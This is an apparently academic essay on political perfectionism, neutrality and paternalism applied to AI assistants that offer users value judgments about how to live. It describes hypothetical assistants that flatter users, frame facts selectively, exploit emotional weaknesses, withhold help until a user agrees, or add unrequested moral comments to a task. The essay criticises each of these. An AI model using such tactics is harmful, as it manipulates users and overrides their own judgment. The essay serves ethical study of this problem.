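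Billingham replies on Raz's behalf that Quong has assumed the man was entitled to keep the £20. Raz thinks people owe one another the conditions of autonomy, including an adequate range of good options. If the tax helps to pay what the man already owes, it doesn't manipulate him. Billingham says this reply works only if people would lack adequate options without the state's help.

George Sher answers Waldron more directly. He points out that every government shapes people's preferences and incentives by nonrational means, whatever it does. A new road makes some ways of life easier and others harder, even if nobody intended this. Sher concludes that a government doesn't reduce autonomy further merely by producing such effects on purpose.

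The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon has to use one figure or the other, or at least put one first, so some people see nothing manipulative in choosing the order deliberately. The entry warns against this inference. Flatmates who share a kitchen, for example, can't avoid leaving some mess, but it doesn't follow that one of them may leave it on purpose for someone he dislikes.

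Sher's answer has the same weakness. He may be right that a £20 incentive has the same effect on people's options whether or not anyone planned it, but Raz's independence condition is partly about whether someone did. That is why it matters whether the man's sister cut the cable or the storm broke it.

Wall has a better answer, which is that every society gives its members an "ethical environment" of options and pressures, and some of these pressures interfere with rational decisions. A well-designed measure could counteract them. If games companies use daily rewards to keep people playing, a state that paid for games without such rewards might leave the man better able to judge whether he wants to play. On this view, a measure's effect on autonomy depends on whether it helps people respond to the reasons for and against their options.

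Wall accepts that this doesn't fully answer Waldron's complaint about insult. A measure that helps people make up their own minds seems harmless, but one that encourages them to choose opera over gambling may still seem condescending. Wall says perfectionists can reply that treating people as capable of error doesn't insult them, since a state also treats them this way when it enforces a disputed view of justice.

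### Why argument escapes the objection

Perfectionists who only want to argue don't need to settle the dispute about subsidies. When the assistant tells the man that gaming all day would leave little room for friends, it doesn't make his games more expensive or less enjoyable. He may come to think differently about his options, but the options stay the same. Waldron wants people to decide on the merits, and this kind of argument is about the merits. Even Ronald Dworkin, who thinks people may have a right to ethical independence that rules out state perfectionism, accepts that other people's examples and exhortations will influence how we live. He objects to political majorities imposing their decisions on everyone.

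Between people, though, rejecting an argument often has consequences. If a friend tells the man that his plan is a mistake, he may worry about losing her good opinion if he goes ahead. If his boss had said it while he still had a job, he could have had much more to lose. Most users lose little when an assistant disapproves of their plans, although someone attached to a companion chatbot may lose more. An assistant can also create such consequences through the quality of its help. If it drew up a careful budget for charity work and a sloppy one for gaming, it would be penalizing the man for choosing gaming while claiming only to argue with him.

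An argument that changes no payoffs can still be manipulative, because it can distort how someone thinks about them. Nozick's account is about changes to the situation in which a person chooses, so it isn't much help here. Robert Noggle's 1996 paper "Manipulative Actions" offers a more useful definition. Noggle starts from the ideals that apply to our mental states. Beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit what we have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, as the influencer understands them. On this definition, a person who sincerely tries to frighten you about something she thinks is frightening isn't manipulating you, even if she is wrong.

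### Seven ways to influence a user

Refusing to help until the user agrees is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, says that someone coerces a person only if he leaves her in what she regards as a worse position than she would otherwise have been in. An assistant that makes budgets for anyone who asks puts a user in a worse position when it demands that he give up his view first. If it didn't normally make budgets and offered him one as a reward for agreeing, that would be a bribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism also counts imposing conditions as a clear case of interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy.

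This coercion is very mild, but how much pressure counts as coercion may depend on why we are asking. Burra describes Alan Wertheimer's survey of the law, which found that informal pressure is enough in some contexts, but that it takes much more to excuse someone for a wrong. The assistant's threat to withhold a spreadsheet would not excuse the man for a crime. It is still the wrong kind of pressure, because his need for a budget is no evidence about whether gaming makes a good life. Refusing to help him defraud pensioners is different, because the assistant is declining to take part in a harm, without demanding that he change his opinions in return for its services.

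Selecting facts is harder to classify because every answer leaves things out. Leaving out a fact is manipulative when the aim is to give the man a belief that the full evidence doesn't support. The assistant can ask itself whether he would probably change his mind if he saw what it had omitted. If it warns him that gamers can become isolated and deliberately omits that many people play with friends, it fails this test. It can leave out the history of games consoles without misleading anyone. A reasoned judgment can pass the test by including what counts against it, as in the inheritance example, where the assistant says it would worry much less if he played with friends.

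An assistant has to frame information somehow, but it can avoid loaded framing. When it knows that people choose differently depending on which of two equivalent descriptions they hear, it can give both. A surgeon, for example, can explain that 90% survival and 10% fatality are the same result. Evaluative words are less of a problem when the assistant is openly making a judgment. "I think this would waste your talents" is blunt, but the user can see that it is an opinion and ask for the reasons. "People who waste their days on games often ask me about budgeting" presents the same kind of judgment as if it were fact.

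Flattery is manipulative when the assistant uses it to win agreement. If it tells a user that someone as perceptive as he is will surely see the value of friendship, it invites him to agree so that he can go on thinking of himself as perceptive. Even if he is perceptive, that is no reason to think friendship is valuable. Praise can be a legitimate part of an argument when it is true and bears on the question. If he ran a team of ten at work, telling him that he could probably run a local club gives him evidence about one of his options. Flattery can also distort his judgment in favour of a plan he already has, as when the assistant calls it brilliant because he seems to want approval.

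An emotional appeal that is accurate and relevant isn't manipulative on Noggle's definition. The assistant might ask the man who would visit him in hospital. If he can't think of anyone, he may feel afraid, but some fear suits his situation and may help him notice something he has been ignoring. The same question would be manipulative if the assistant knew he had plenty of friends and asked in order to panic him, or if it waited to ask until he was too upset to think clearly. Even then, it wouldn't be coercion in the narrow sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, which excludes emotional manipulation and mere disapproval.

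Tailoring arguments to a profile can be respectful or manipulative, depending on what the assistant takes from the profile. If it knows that the man loved coaching his nephew's football team, it can begin its argument from that experience. Gaus's better economics teacher does something similar when she pitches her lectures at a level her students can follow. If the assistant learns from the profile that he gives in when he feels guilty, and brings up his late mother for that reason, it is using a weakness in his reasoning to bypass his judgment.

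An assistant could also give religious arguments to religious users and secular ones to atheists. This is fine if it thinks each argument has some force. If it thinks the religious argument is worthless and uses it only because it will persuade the user, it is trying to get the user to believe something for what it regards as a bad reason. That is manipulation by Noggle's definition, and it also fails Galston's demand for true reasons. The assistant could avoid this by presenting the argument as one the user's tradition offers and saying that it does not itself rely on that argument.

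Repetition across sessions can turn harmless remarks into manipulation. Repeating the same argument about friendship adds no evidence, so if the man has already understood and rejected it, the repetition can persuade him only by making the claim feel familiar or by wearing him down. The assistant has a good reason to return to the subject if he asks, or if he mentions something new, such as that his gaming friends have moved away. Otherwise, it should treat his earlier answer as settling the matter for now. An assistant with no memory of past sessions can repeat itself innocently, but a developer that noticed the pattern and left it in place because it changed people's minds would be responsible for it.

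### Where the definition leaves hard cases

Noggle's definition depends on what the influencer believes. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to treat gaming as shameful, and it tells a man who games that he ought to be ashamed. If the assistant can have beliefs and sincerely regards shame as the right response, it isn't manipulating him on this definition, although he would feel the same pressure from an assistant that only pretended to believe this. The shaming may still be disrespectful for other reasons, such as denigrating him.

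Noggle's definition also requires the influencer to be trying to do something, and it is unclear whether an assistant tries to do anything in the relevant sense. It might flatter users only because people rated flattering answers highly during training, without anyone at the company wanting it to. There might then be no manipulator under this definition. A broader definition that doesn't depend on anyone's aims would still count the flattery as manipulation. This seems more useful for assessing an assistant's answers, while the narrower definition helps decide whether to blame anyone for them.

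It is also unclear whether the definition counts using one bias to correct another as manipulation. Suppose a patient is irrationally afraid of an operation that she has very good reason to have, and her surgeon calms her by mentioning only the 90% survival rate. He is trying to bring her fear closer to what the situation warrants, but he is relying on people's tendency to find a 90% survival rate less frightening than a 10% death rate. An assistant might likewise exaggerate the pleasures of a club to a man because it thinks he underrates them. Even if he ended up with a more accurate view of clubs, he wouldn't have reached it through his own judgment. The assistant could instead tell him that people often underestimate how much they will enjoy meeting strangers, and let him decide whether that is true of him.

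## Which judgments may be promoted, and by whom

An assistant that never pressured or tricked anyone could still share its opinions far too freely. It might tell users, openly and with reasons, that Buddhism is the truest religion or that poetry is worth more than football. Few liberal perfectionists want a state to promote judgments like these. In *Legitimacy, unanimity, and perfectionism*, Joseph Chan (2000) defends moderate perfectionism, in which the state promotes the good by non-coercive means and relies on specific, widely acceptable judgments.

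### Chan's moderate perfectionism

Chan starts from a simple question. If people care about living well, why shouldn't the state help them do it? Neutralists answer that people disagree about what living well involves. A state that chose one answer would lack legitimacy with reasonable citizens who rejected it, and could keep its policy going only by oppression. According to de Araujo, Mauricio Junior and colleagues (2024), in *A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan*, Chan thinks this is a good objection to promoting something like a religion, which covers the whole of life and expects complete commitment. But many beliefs about the good life are much more limited. He sorts them into four kinds:

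- Judgments about agency goods, the virtues or dispositions that are part of a good life, such as courage and sincerity.
- Judgments about prudential goods, which contribute to a good life, such as knowledge, human relationships and aesthetic experience.
- Local comparisons between particular ways of life.
- Comprehensive doctrines, which rank goods and ways of life across the board.

Chan finds little reasonable disagreement about agency and prudential goods, although people weigh them differently. He points out that neutralists also rely on substantive values, such as autonomy and equality. He thinks some local comparisons are just as hard to dispute reasonably. He compares a bright, honest person who has a gift for music and philosophy, a good family and good friends with a drug addict who gives up everything else to feed the addiction. He thinks no reasonable person would deny that the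 first person has the better life. But he wouldn't let the state rely on a comprehensive doctrine, and he says even liberal perfectionists would reject a policy that ranked every good.

The reasoned judgment in the inheritance example resembles Chan's judgment about addiction. It appeals to close relationships, which are one of Chan's prudential goods, and it makes a local comparison by calling the man's plan poorer than others he can afford. But this comparison is harder than Chan's, because someone who games all day may be healthy, cheerful and honest, and some reasonable people would say he has nothing to regret. Chan's example supports a firm judgment about addiction but at most a tentative one about gaming, so the assistant was right to say "probably".

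Chan limits how the state may promote the good life as well as which judgments it may promote. He prefers subsidies to imprisonment, and he wants the state to weigh the good life against its other aims. He also wants the good life to have many promoters, with the state helping civil society but not necessarily taking the lead.

According to de Araujo and colleagues, Chan says that moderate perfectionism respects individuals' autonomy because it doesn't coerce them. This is a weaker standard than Galston's idea that people show respect by offering their reasons. A state could meet Chan's standard by making concert tickets cheaper without explaining why.

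Chan came closer to Galston in his 2014 book *Confucian Perfectionism*, where he rests his case mainly on civility. Mang (2017) explains in *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society* that by civility Chan means a concern for the bond between citizens that survives their disagreements. Civil citizens are open-minded and justify their views in ways that others can understand and accept. So a Confucian who wants the state to promote filial piety has to give reasons that don't depend on Confucianism. If she argued that filial piety is central to the doctrine, she would be asking everyone else to accept the doctrine's authority.

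Mang thinks nearly everyone can see the value of close relationships, but that people have little reason to value filial piety, as Confucians understand it, unless they already favour Confucianism. Suppose a user asks whether to move home to look after her elderly mother. On Mang's view, a moderate perfectionist could tell her that time with a parent she loves is likely to matter to her later, but not that a good daughter owes her mother obedience.

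### Gaus's demand and Mang's reply

Gaus would object to promoting even the goods that everyone accepts. In his view, every citizen must have a conclusive reason to accept a law, and a shared value such as health doesn't provide one because people always disagree about how to rank the values they share. He therefore rejects almost all perfectionist policies. He bases the demand for conclusive reasons on the idea that people are morally free and equal. Nobody is under anyone else's moral authority, so people who make moral claims on others must offer claims that those others can validate from their own point of view.

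Mang begins his reply by admitting that Chan's judgments have exceptions. Human relationships might have no value for some hermits, and a few novelists and rock musicians might need hard drugs to do their best work. He therefore qualifies the judgments, so that a state can say that relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". This is still a claim about what is good for people, and a survey of their opinions couldn't settle it. Mang supports it with ordinary observations, such as that friends relieve loneliness, share our pleasure in good news and help us do things we couldn't manage alone. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, adds that long-term obsessive gambling seriously harms most people, and that endlessly repetitive work with no human contact impoverishes most lives.

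In 2013 Mang thought that everyone should accept such judgments beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, the hermit could complain that his taxes pay for other people's social lives. Mang answers with the case of John, who rightly thinks that art has no value for him. It would be wrong to make John take a three-year art course under threat of prison. But if the state spends a little of his tax on museums, it coerces him only indirectly, and he can go on living as he likes. Mang thinks this is justified if the state uses tax money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way and each type of policy is clearly important for public welfare. He compares such taxes to a college fee, which pays for job-interview workshops that a future academic will never attend and also for scholarships that she may win.

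He also denies that the state has to rank relationships above solitude. It can promote relationships because they matter a great deal to more people, while accepting that solitude is more valuable for a hermit.

This probably wouldn't satisfy Gaus. John could agree that museums are good for most people and still think the money would do more good in hospitals. He would then have a reason to accept the tax, but not a conclusive one. Mang's argument works better as a case that Gaus demands too much.

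Much of this dispute is about taxation, and that part doesn't apply when an assistant only talks. When an assistant recommends friends to the man, he doesn't pay for anyone else's friendships, so there is no indirect coercion to justify and no need to compensate the hermits by providing libraries. If a government funded the assistant through taxes, Gaus's complaint would apply again, but to the funding and not to what the assistant said.

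Mang's qualified judgments are still useful in conversation, and an assistant can use them more precisely than a state can. Jonathan Quong points out that a state usually can't make fine distinctions between citizens, so a policy that suits most people will also apply to the exceptions. An assistant can ask a user whether he is an exception. In the inheritance example, the assistant's qualified judgment that "most people's lives go better" with close relationships supports only a presumption about the man. The assistant needs to know something about his life to go beyond that presumption, which weakens if he says he has been happiest alone.

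### Does the moderate version stand up?

Wall doubts that perfectionists gain much by being moderate. He raises the problem in his review of Chan's *Confucian Perfectionism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and Mang tries to answer it in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. A comprehensive perfectionist bases politics on a full moral theory, as Raz does with his theory of autonomy. Wall argues that such a theory needn't be rigid or uncivil, since it could explain why civility matters and why nobody should impose the theory on everyone else. In that case, there may be no significant difference between comprehensive and moderate perfectionism. A critic could add that moderate perfectionists need a full theory too, because they can't completely justify civility without one.

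Mang replies that people can have good reasons to value friendship and civility without a complete justification that settles questions in metaphysics. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect citizens to agree on a comprehensive theory, even a civil one, so they can't use one to justify laws to each other. Officials would also find it hard to tell the public only the uncontroversial parts of the theory.

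Mang seems right about where an assistant should start. It can tell the man that friends would notice if he fell ill without mentioning Aristotle. But a user can keep asking why, which citizens debating museums rarely do. If he asks why it matters whether anyone notices, and then why that matters, the assistant will soon have to make claims that only some philosophers accept. No law depends on the answer, so the assistant can continue, but it should tell him that its claims are no longer widely shared.

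Another challenge is that if civility matters so much, an official may appeal to any popular belief, true or not. Mang answers that judgments have to be sound as well as widely acceptable. An official who deliberately appeals to popular racist beliefs fails to respect citizens as rational moral persons, even if nearly all of them share those beliefs.

Collis Tahzib largely agrees with moderate perfectionists but thinks they don't explain clearly what they mean when they claim that reasonable people accept certain judgments. If the claim is about actual people, confirming it would take a huge amount of research, and someone could sensibly reject any of the judgments. Tahzib instead builds some perfectionist values into the definition of a reasonable citizen. Just as Rawls's reasonable citizens accept freedom and equality, Tahzib's accept the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence.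 Someone who denied that artistic excellence has intrinsic value would count as unreasonable, and the state could dismiss his objection to paying for galleries.

Mang replies that this risks arguing in a circle, because a definition won't give someone who doubts that art is valuable any reason to change his mind. He prefers to give reasons for each judgment, and he no longer holds that perfectionists must show that nobody can reasonably reject the judgment. Tahzib was right that this earlier view caused a gap, and Mang now tries to do without it.

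Mang's reply suits an assistant better than Tahzib's proposal would. If the man said he saw no value in friendship, an assistant that classed him as unreasonable would have nothing to say to him, while one that had to defend its judgment would at least keep talking to him. But once Mang gives up the claim about reasonable rejection, he can't say that the judgment is beyond dispute, only that good reasons support it and most people accept it.

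### Medicine or the violin

An 18-year-old has offers from a medical school and a conservatoire. She is good at both subjects and loves both, and she asks an assistant which life would be better. Both lives are rich in the goods on Chan's list. Judging either one better would require the kind of ranking he avoids.

Wall has proposed that a state that promotes the good should be neutral between two ideals of a good life when reason can't rank them, a principle he calls restricted neutrality. Perfectionists can accept this because they want officials to act on valid reasons about how to live, and if reason can't rank a life in medicine and a life in music, there is no valid reason to call either one better.

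People can easily confuse not knowing which life is better with there being no answer. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz describes a way to tell when neither of two options is better and they aren't equal either. Suppose the conservatoire adds a small grant to its offer. The violin with the grant is better than the violin without it, so if the two lives had been equal in value, the grant would now make the violin better than medicine. If it doesn't, the lives weren't equal. The test isn't conclusive, because someone who was merely unsure might also say that the grant made no difference. But it seems odd to think that a few hundred pounds could settle whether a life in medicine is worth more than a life playing the violin.

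Under restricted neutrality, an assistant could reply:

> I don't think either life is better. Doctors relieve a lot of suffering, and violinists make something beautiful. I can't see a good way to rank those. One of them may still suit you better. Which would you enjoy on an ordinary day ten years from now? How would you feel about a musician's income?

This reply doesn't say which life is better, but it isn't fully neutral. It says that both lives are good and that they can't be ranked. Her grandmother, who thinks that nothing compares with saving lives, would reject the second claim. Larmore's neutrality would require a state to set aside even that claim, because reasonable people disagree about it.

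The principle also doesn't prevent the assistant from advising her on her own choice. If she faints at the sight of blood, or practises only because her father makes her, that is a reason for her to choose one course over the other, but it doesn't show that one is a better life for people in general.

In the inheritance case, the man has the time and money for both games and friendship, so the assistant doesn't have to rank them. He could play for thirty hours a week, see friends on two evenings and learn to cook, which would keep most of what he likes about his plan and add things it lacks. The assistant can call his plan poorer than this alternative without saying how much any of those things is worth. At least in this case, this argument is also the best answer to Gaus's complaint about rankings. It fails if the man says anything less than full-time gaming would spoil it for him, because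 the assistant would then have to compare what he would gain with what he would lose.

The result also depends on the kind of gaming he has in mind. If he means to train with a team for tournaments, his plan offers skill and close companionship, which makes it more like playing the violin. In that case, an assistant shouldn't tell him that running a charity would be a better life.

Many cases will fall in between, and restricted neutrality gives no method for deciding whether reason can rank two lives. A neutralist might say that it hardly ever can. Mang thinks that the better we understand Chinese and Western painting, the harder it becomes to say which has more intrinsic value. It may help to ask whether the same is true of two ways of life. Someone who knows a good doctor and a good violinist well would probably find it harder to rank their lives than a stranger would. People who have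 been both lonely and surrounded by friends don't usually seem to find those hard to compare. If the assistant can't tell which sort of case it is dealing with, it should say so and not give a verdict.

### A few assistants and many listeners

A careers adviser with a slight preference for medicine might turn one or two violinists away from music. Suppose an assistant had the same preference, 50,000 students asked it whether to pursue medicine or music, and it swayed one in fifty of them. A thousand people would then give up music for no good reason. The most widely used assistants each have hundreds of millions of users, and a few companies build them, so even a small bias matters.

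Chan's case relies on there being many centres of influence. As de Araujo and colleagues explain, neutralists who oppose state perfectionism accept social perfectionism, in which groups and associations promote their own ideals among their members. They object only when the state does this, because the state can coerce people. An assistant doesn't fit either category well. It can't fine or imprison anyone, so neutralists should treat it more like a club than a government, but unlike any club, it gives personal advice to more people than most governments rule.

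It is hard to see how having many users could directly make a judgment disrespectful when it would otherwise be fine. The man reads the same reasons and is just as free to reject them whether the assistant has ten users or 500 million.

Scale could still affect him indirectly. Suppose he checks the assistant's opinion with his sister, a friend and a newspaper columnist, and all three got their opinions from the same assistant. He would hear one opinion four times and mistake it for independent agreement. Nobody would have manipulated him, but he would be worse at judging the advice than he thought.

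The more serious problem is the combined effect on all users. Mang mentions, but doesn't examine, two arguments for neutrality that he says are less popular with neutralists. One is that the state can be wrong about the good life. The other is that a neutral state lets different conceptions of the good compete, which tends to produce the most valuable ways of life. Both concerns are more serious when one adviser reaches so many people. If the man's friend is wrong about gaming, she misleads one person, but if a million people ask an assistant about similar plans and its advice is wrong for one in fifty, it misleads 20,000 of them in the same way. Fewer people would also try unusual ways of living, so it would take longer to find out that some of them are good.

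Sticking to widely accepted judgments doesn't remove this risk. A century ago, many people agreed that a woman's life was incomplete without marriage. An assistant that followed popular opinion would have repeated this to millions of women and made it harder for anyone to notice the mistake. Mang requires a judgment to be sound, which rules this one out in principle, but people rarely recognize their own era's mistakes. The assistant would have done less damage if it had given its reasons, because some of those women could have seen that the reasons were weak.

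All this gives an assistant a reason to be more cautious than a friend. A friend can tell the would-be monk that monastic life is a waste, and the monk-to-be will hear other opinions from other friends. An assistant that said this to everyone who asked could noticeably reduce the number of monks. This doesn't show that an assistant must avoid value judgments, and an identical list of considerations sent to everyone could also push many people the same way. But an assistant has good reason to keep to judgments like Mang's and to be quick to admit exceptions.

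Competition between companies would help somewhat. If one assistant developed a bias against monasteries, users could compare its answers with another's. But companies train their assistants on much of the same text and with similar methods, so rival products may share a bias. Many users will also consult only one assistant. Competition could also encourage flattery, because a company might find that users prefer to hear that their plans are excellent.

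A developer could also vary the assistant's answers, though whether this is a good option depends on what varies. The assistant could praise monastic life to half its users and criticize it to the rest. This would keep opinion in society diverse, but the assistant would be giving at least half the users a verdict it had no good reason to give. Mang objects to a similar proposal that states could be fair by promoting Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and other religious values in different periods. He expects this to offend everyone, because conflicting doctrines can't all be true and a state that backed them in turn would show "a terrible lack of consistency of principle".

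Mang has no such objection to promoting a wide variety of compatible goods. An assistant could follow his example by mentioning music to one user and football to another, depending on what they have enjoyed before. It would then encourage different lives without contradicting to one user what it told another. Developers could also offer assistants with a declared outlook, such as Catholic or Confucian. These would be more like the associations in Chan's civil society, since people would know what they were joining. However, some users would choose an assistant that already agreed with them.

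An assistant can also refer people to others who may influence their judgment. After giving the man its opinion, it could suggest that he talk to someone who stopped working at forty and to a friend who knows what he is like when he has nothing to do. They may disagree with the assistant, and they know things about early retirement or about him that it doesn't.

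## Whether offering reasons can itself be disrespectful

John Stuart Mill thought that people who see someone making a mistake about his own life may reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, as long as they don't compel him. As Cholbi (2016) points out, such remarks suggest that paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good, is wrong because it moves them by something other than reasons. If so, an adviser who only offers reasons can't be paternalistic. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even offering reasons can be paternalistic. This is a serious objection to the argument for giving reasons, because it applies even when the adviser uses no force or tricks.

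### Peter and Claire

In Tsai's main example, Claire, an adult, has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from PhD programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. He doubts that she will consider everything she should, and he isn't open to her changing his mind. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, job market forecasts and testimonials about what each profession is like for women, and he makes it clear that he wants her to choose law.

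Peter may have told her nothing false, and he hasn't changed what either career pays, so Waldron's complaint about subsidies doesn't apply. Tsai still thinks that he has treated her paternalistically. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, lists the three conditions that Tsai thinks are jointly enough to make giving reasons paternalistic:

1. Distrust: the speaker acts because he doubts that the listener can gather and weigh the evidence well enough to serve her own interests.
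2. Conveyance: he communicates this doubt to her, directly or indirectly.
3. Intrusion: he breaks into her deliberation and prevents the independent engagement with reasons that she needs to make the decision her own.

Peter meets all three. He worries about how Claire will decide as well as what she will decide. He brings her a full dossier when she still has a month left, which shows her that he doesn't expect her to compile one herself. And even if she ends up choosing philosophy, she can no longer find out how she would have thought through the question on her own. She might have asked herself how much money matters to her before looking up any salaries.

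Tsai can accept that Peter engages Claire's ability to reason, but he argues that Peter also insults it. Openly arguing against someone's values is therefore compatible with respect only when the adviser does not do what Peter does.

But most of what Peter gives Claire is factual. If, for the same reason, he had brought her a balanced list of considerations that evening, she could have made much the same complaint. So Tsai's objection applies to unwanted help with thinking, whether or not it includes a verdict, and an assistant can't avoid it just by leaving out its conclusion.

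In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai adds that a lot depends on who is speaking and to whom. An official who says that Americans need to save more money insults nobody in particular, but your mother-in-law can insult you by telling you the same thing. Friends can often give advice that would be offensive from a stranger, because they share a history and have let each other see their weaknesses. Being helped can also make someone feel less than an equal, but friends help each other.

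An assistant speaks to one person at a time, like the mother-in-law, and it usually has little of a friend's freedom to interfere. The man with the inheritance has never talked the assistant out of a bad decision, as he might have done for a friend. So whether he asked for its view matters more than it would for a friend.

### Replies to Tsai

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that offering reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. It argues that offering them is wrong when it goes against the listener's will, not because it undermines the value of her life. The two accounts differ if Claire asks Peter for every statistic he can find, since he may still doubt her judgment but is doing what she wants. They also differ if a friend who thinks highly of her judgment keeps sending her articles after she has told him to stop. The friend is plainly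 in the wrong, and the appeal to her will explains why. It explains less well what would be wrong if Peter gave her the statistics she had asked for and told her he'd known she would never manage alone.

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, Peter is using the method badly, and the method itself is not to blame. However, Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that even uncontroversial cases of rational persuasion can be wrong, for instance by treating someone as less than a rational equal, and that online settings make this more likely, worse or more widespread. In their core cases, one person intentionally gets another to adopt an attitude only by explicitly giving her genuine reasons, and she adopts it because she recognizes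 them. Peter's case could fit this description if Claire chose law because of the salaries. Her complaint is the same whether we call his behaviour wrongful persuasion or a poor attempt at persuasion.

Galley's more useful reply is that each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees. Anyone who tries to persuade people distrusts them at least a little, since there would be no point in speaking to someone who had certainly thought of everything already. If Peter had only suspected that Claire had missed a particular article, his doubt would have been ordinary. He could also have conveyed it more gently, and Tsai himself allows that hedging helps to show that the decision is hers. Finally, Peter could have let her argue back. Galley thinks Peter's refusal to be persuaded is a large part of what makes his intervention objectionable, because it suggests he doesn't see her as a rational equal.

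These changes seem to remove most of the insult. But they also make Peter's intervention much smaller, which suggests that Tsai identified the right faults. Galley has shown that someone can give reasons without committing those faults to any serious degree.

Galley is less convincing about pandering, his term for appealing to concerns the listener already has. He thinks it presupposes distrust of the listener's judgment. But Gaus's better economics teacher also starts from what her students can grasp, and they probably wouldn't be grateful if she showed her trust in them by giving the advanced lecture instead.

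### Quong and equal status

Tsai's objection is about how one person speaks to another, while Jonathan Quong's is about what a state assumes when it promotes a conception of the good. Billingham explains that, for Quong, an act is paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's welfare and is motivated by a negative judgment about that person's ability to improve it himself in the situation. Quong's example is a girlfriend who promises her boyfriend dinner at his favourite restaurant if he finishes his conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise.

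Quong then asks why a state would need to promote good lives at all if everyone already had a fair share of resources. The usual answer is that some people would waste their share through irrationality or weakness of will. Liberals regard the power to plan, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good as part of every citizen's moral status, and Quong thinks the usual answer denies that these people have it. He makes an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone acts rationally, but he thinks few perfectionist policies qualify.

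Matthew Kramer replies that subsidies rest on judgments about what people are disposed to do, not what they are capable of doing. A shopkeeper makes the same kind of judgment when she sets her prices. Billingham thinks this misreads Quong, who uses "capacity" to cover dispositions too, but concedes that the word is odd for the boyfriend, who is surely capable of finishing his paper but tends to give in to football.

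That concession helps perfectionists. Equal status plausibly depends on having the power to plan and revise a life, and people who have that power can still use it badly. This supports Wall's reply to Waldron that treating people as capable of error doesn't insult them. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) goes further and argues, against Quong, that a state doesn't deny or diminish a person's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about their rational capacities or will.

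The reply is even stronger in conversation. Galley distinguishes between thinking someone has made an error and thinking he is incapable of getting the matter right. Only the first gives you a reason to argue with him. A family that confronts an alcoholic may doubt his will, but it must think his judgment is good enough for him to respond to reasons. Likewise, an assistant that tells the man his plan leaves little room for friends relies on his ability to revise his plans, which Quong accuses paternalists of denying.

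This reply only partly answers Tsai. Claire can object that her father expected her to botch this one decision and so took over part of it, without accusing him of denying that she is his equal. Even if he was right about her, he still intruded, because the decision was hers to make. Tsai leaves open whether distrusting a person undervalues her agency when she really is likely to choose badly. *Paternalism at a Distance* doesn't help Peter either, because it argues that states have an advantage over individuals here. General laws are less likely to stigmatize anyone, and they avoid a troubling dynamic between the two parties. An assistant that comments on one man's plans lacks most of this advantage.

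### Dworkin's ethical independence

Ronald Dworkin argues against state perfectionism in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He holds that each person is responsible for deciding what would make his own life a success, and that this gives people a right to ethical independence. A government violates the right when it restricts someone's freedom on the ground that one way of living is better than another, even if officials think he is perfectly competent.

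The right protects the man's authority to decide, so a law against gaming would violate it. An assistant that argues against gaming doesn't, because the right doesn't protect him from hearing that he has decided badly.

Colburn (2012) argues in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* that force is different because successful coercion always diminishes a person's responsibility for how her life goes. Argument doesn't usually do this. If the man cuts down on games because he finds the point about friends convincing, the decision is still his, and he can take the credit or the blame for it.

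The same is true of Claire, so Tsai may overstate how far Peter stops her decision from being her own. But she may want more than responsibility for the decision. Someone who writes in a crossword answer after a friend blurts it out is responsible for writing it, but she wanted to solve the clue herself.

A user can also give up some of this responsibility voluntarily, by asking an assistant what to do and then doing it. Reasons help if he thinks about them. Galley describes "blunt deference", in which a speaker tells someone to believe something because of a fact without expecting him to see why the fact supports it. "Don't do it, the research on loneliness is clear" would invite blunt deference. Explaining that most of the man's friends are colleagues, and that he will have to arrange to see them once he leaves, gives him something he can check.

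### Four versions of the inheritance example

We can compare these theories by varying what the man asks for. The table's column on the listener's will is based on the 2017 reply to Tsai.

| Case | Tsai | The listener's will | Quong | Dworkin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He asks for a verdict and gets one with reasons | Respectful, unless the answer conveys distrust and crowds out his own thinking | Respectful | Respectful, if the assistant is just answering his question | No violation |
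| He asks only for facts and gets a verdict too | Disrespectful if the verdict shows distrust and intrudes | Disrespectful if he didn't want one | Disrespectful if doubt about his judgment prompted it | No violation |
| He asks for a gaming schedule and gets a moral comment too | Usually disrespectful | Usually disrespectful | Usually disrespectful | No violation |
| He asks for a verdict and the assistant refuses | Disrespectful if it refuses because it distrusts him | No unwanted reasons, so no wrong of this kind | Disrespectful if it refuses for his own good because it doubts his judgment | No violation |

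In the second case, he asks what researchers have found about people who stop working early, and says he will draw his own conclusions. Giving him the findings is respectful on every theory. If the assistant adds that he would be making a mistake, it does what Peter did, and does it to someone who has just said he wants to think for himself. It could instead offer to give its opinion ("I can tell you what I think of this, if that's useful"), which lets him decline.

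In the third case, he has stopped asking whether to live this way and wants help doing it. The assistant writes:

> Here's a weekly schedule with six hours of play a day and a long session on Saturdays. Before you start, though, I'd ask whether you'll be proud of a life like this in ten years.

The comment is only one sentence, but it is hard to see why the assistant would include it unless it doubted that he had asked himself the question. The comment also gives him no reason to think he won't be proud of his life, so it can't be defended as offering him one.

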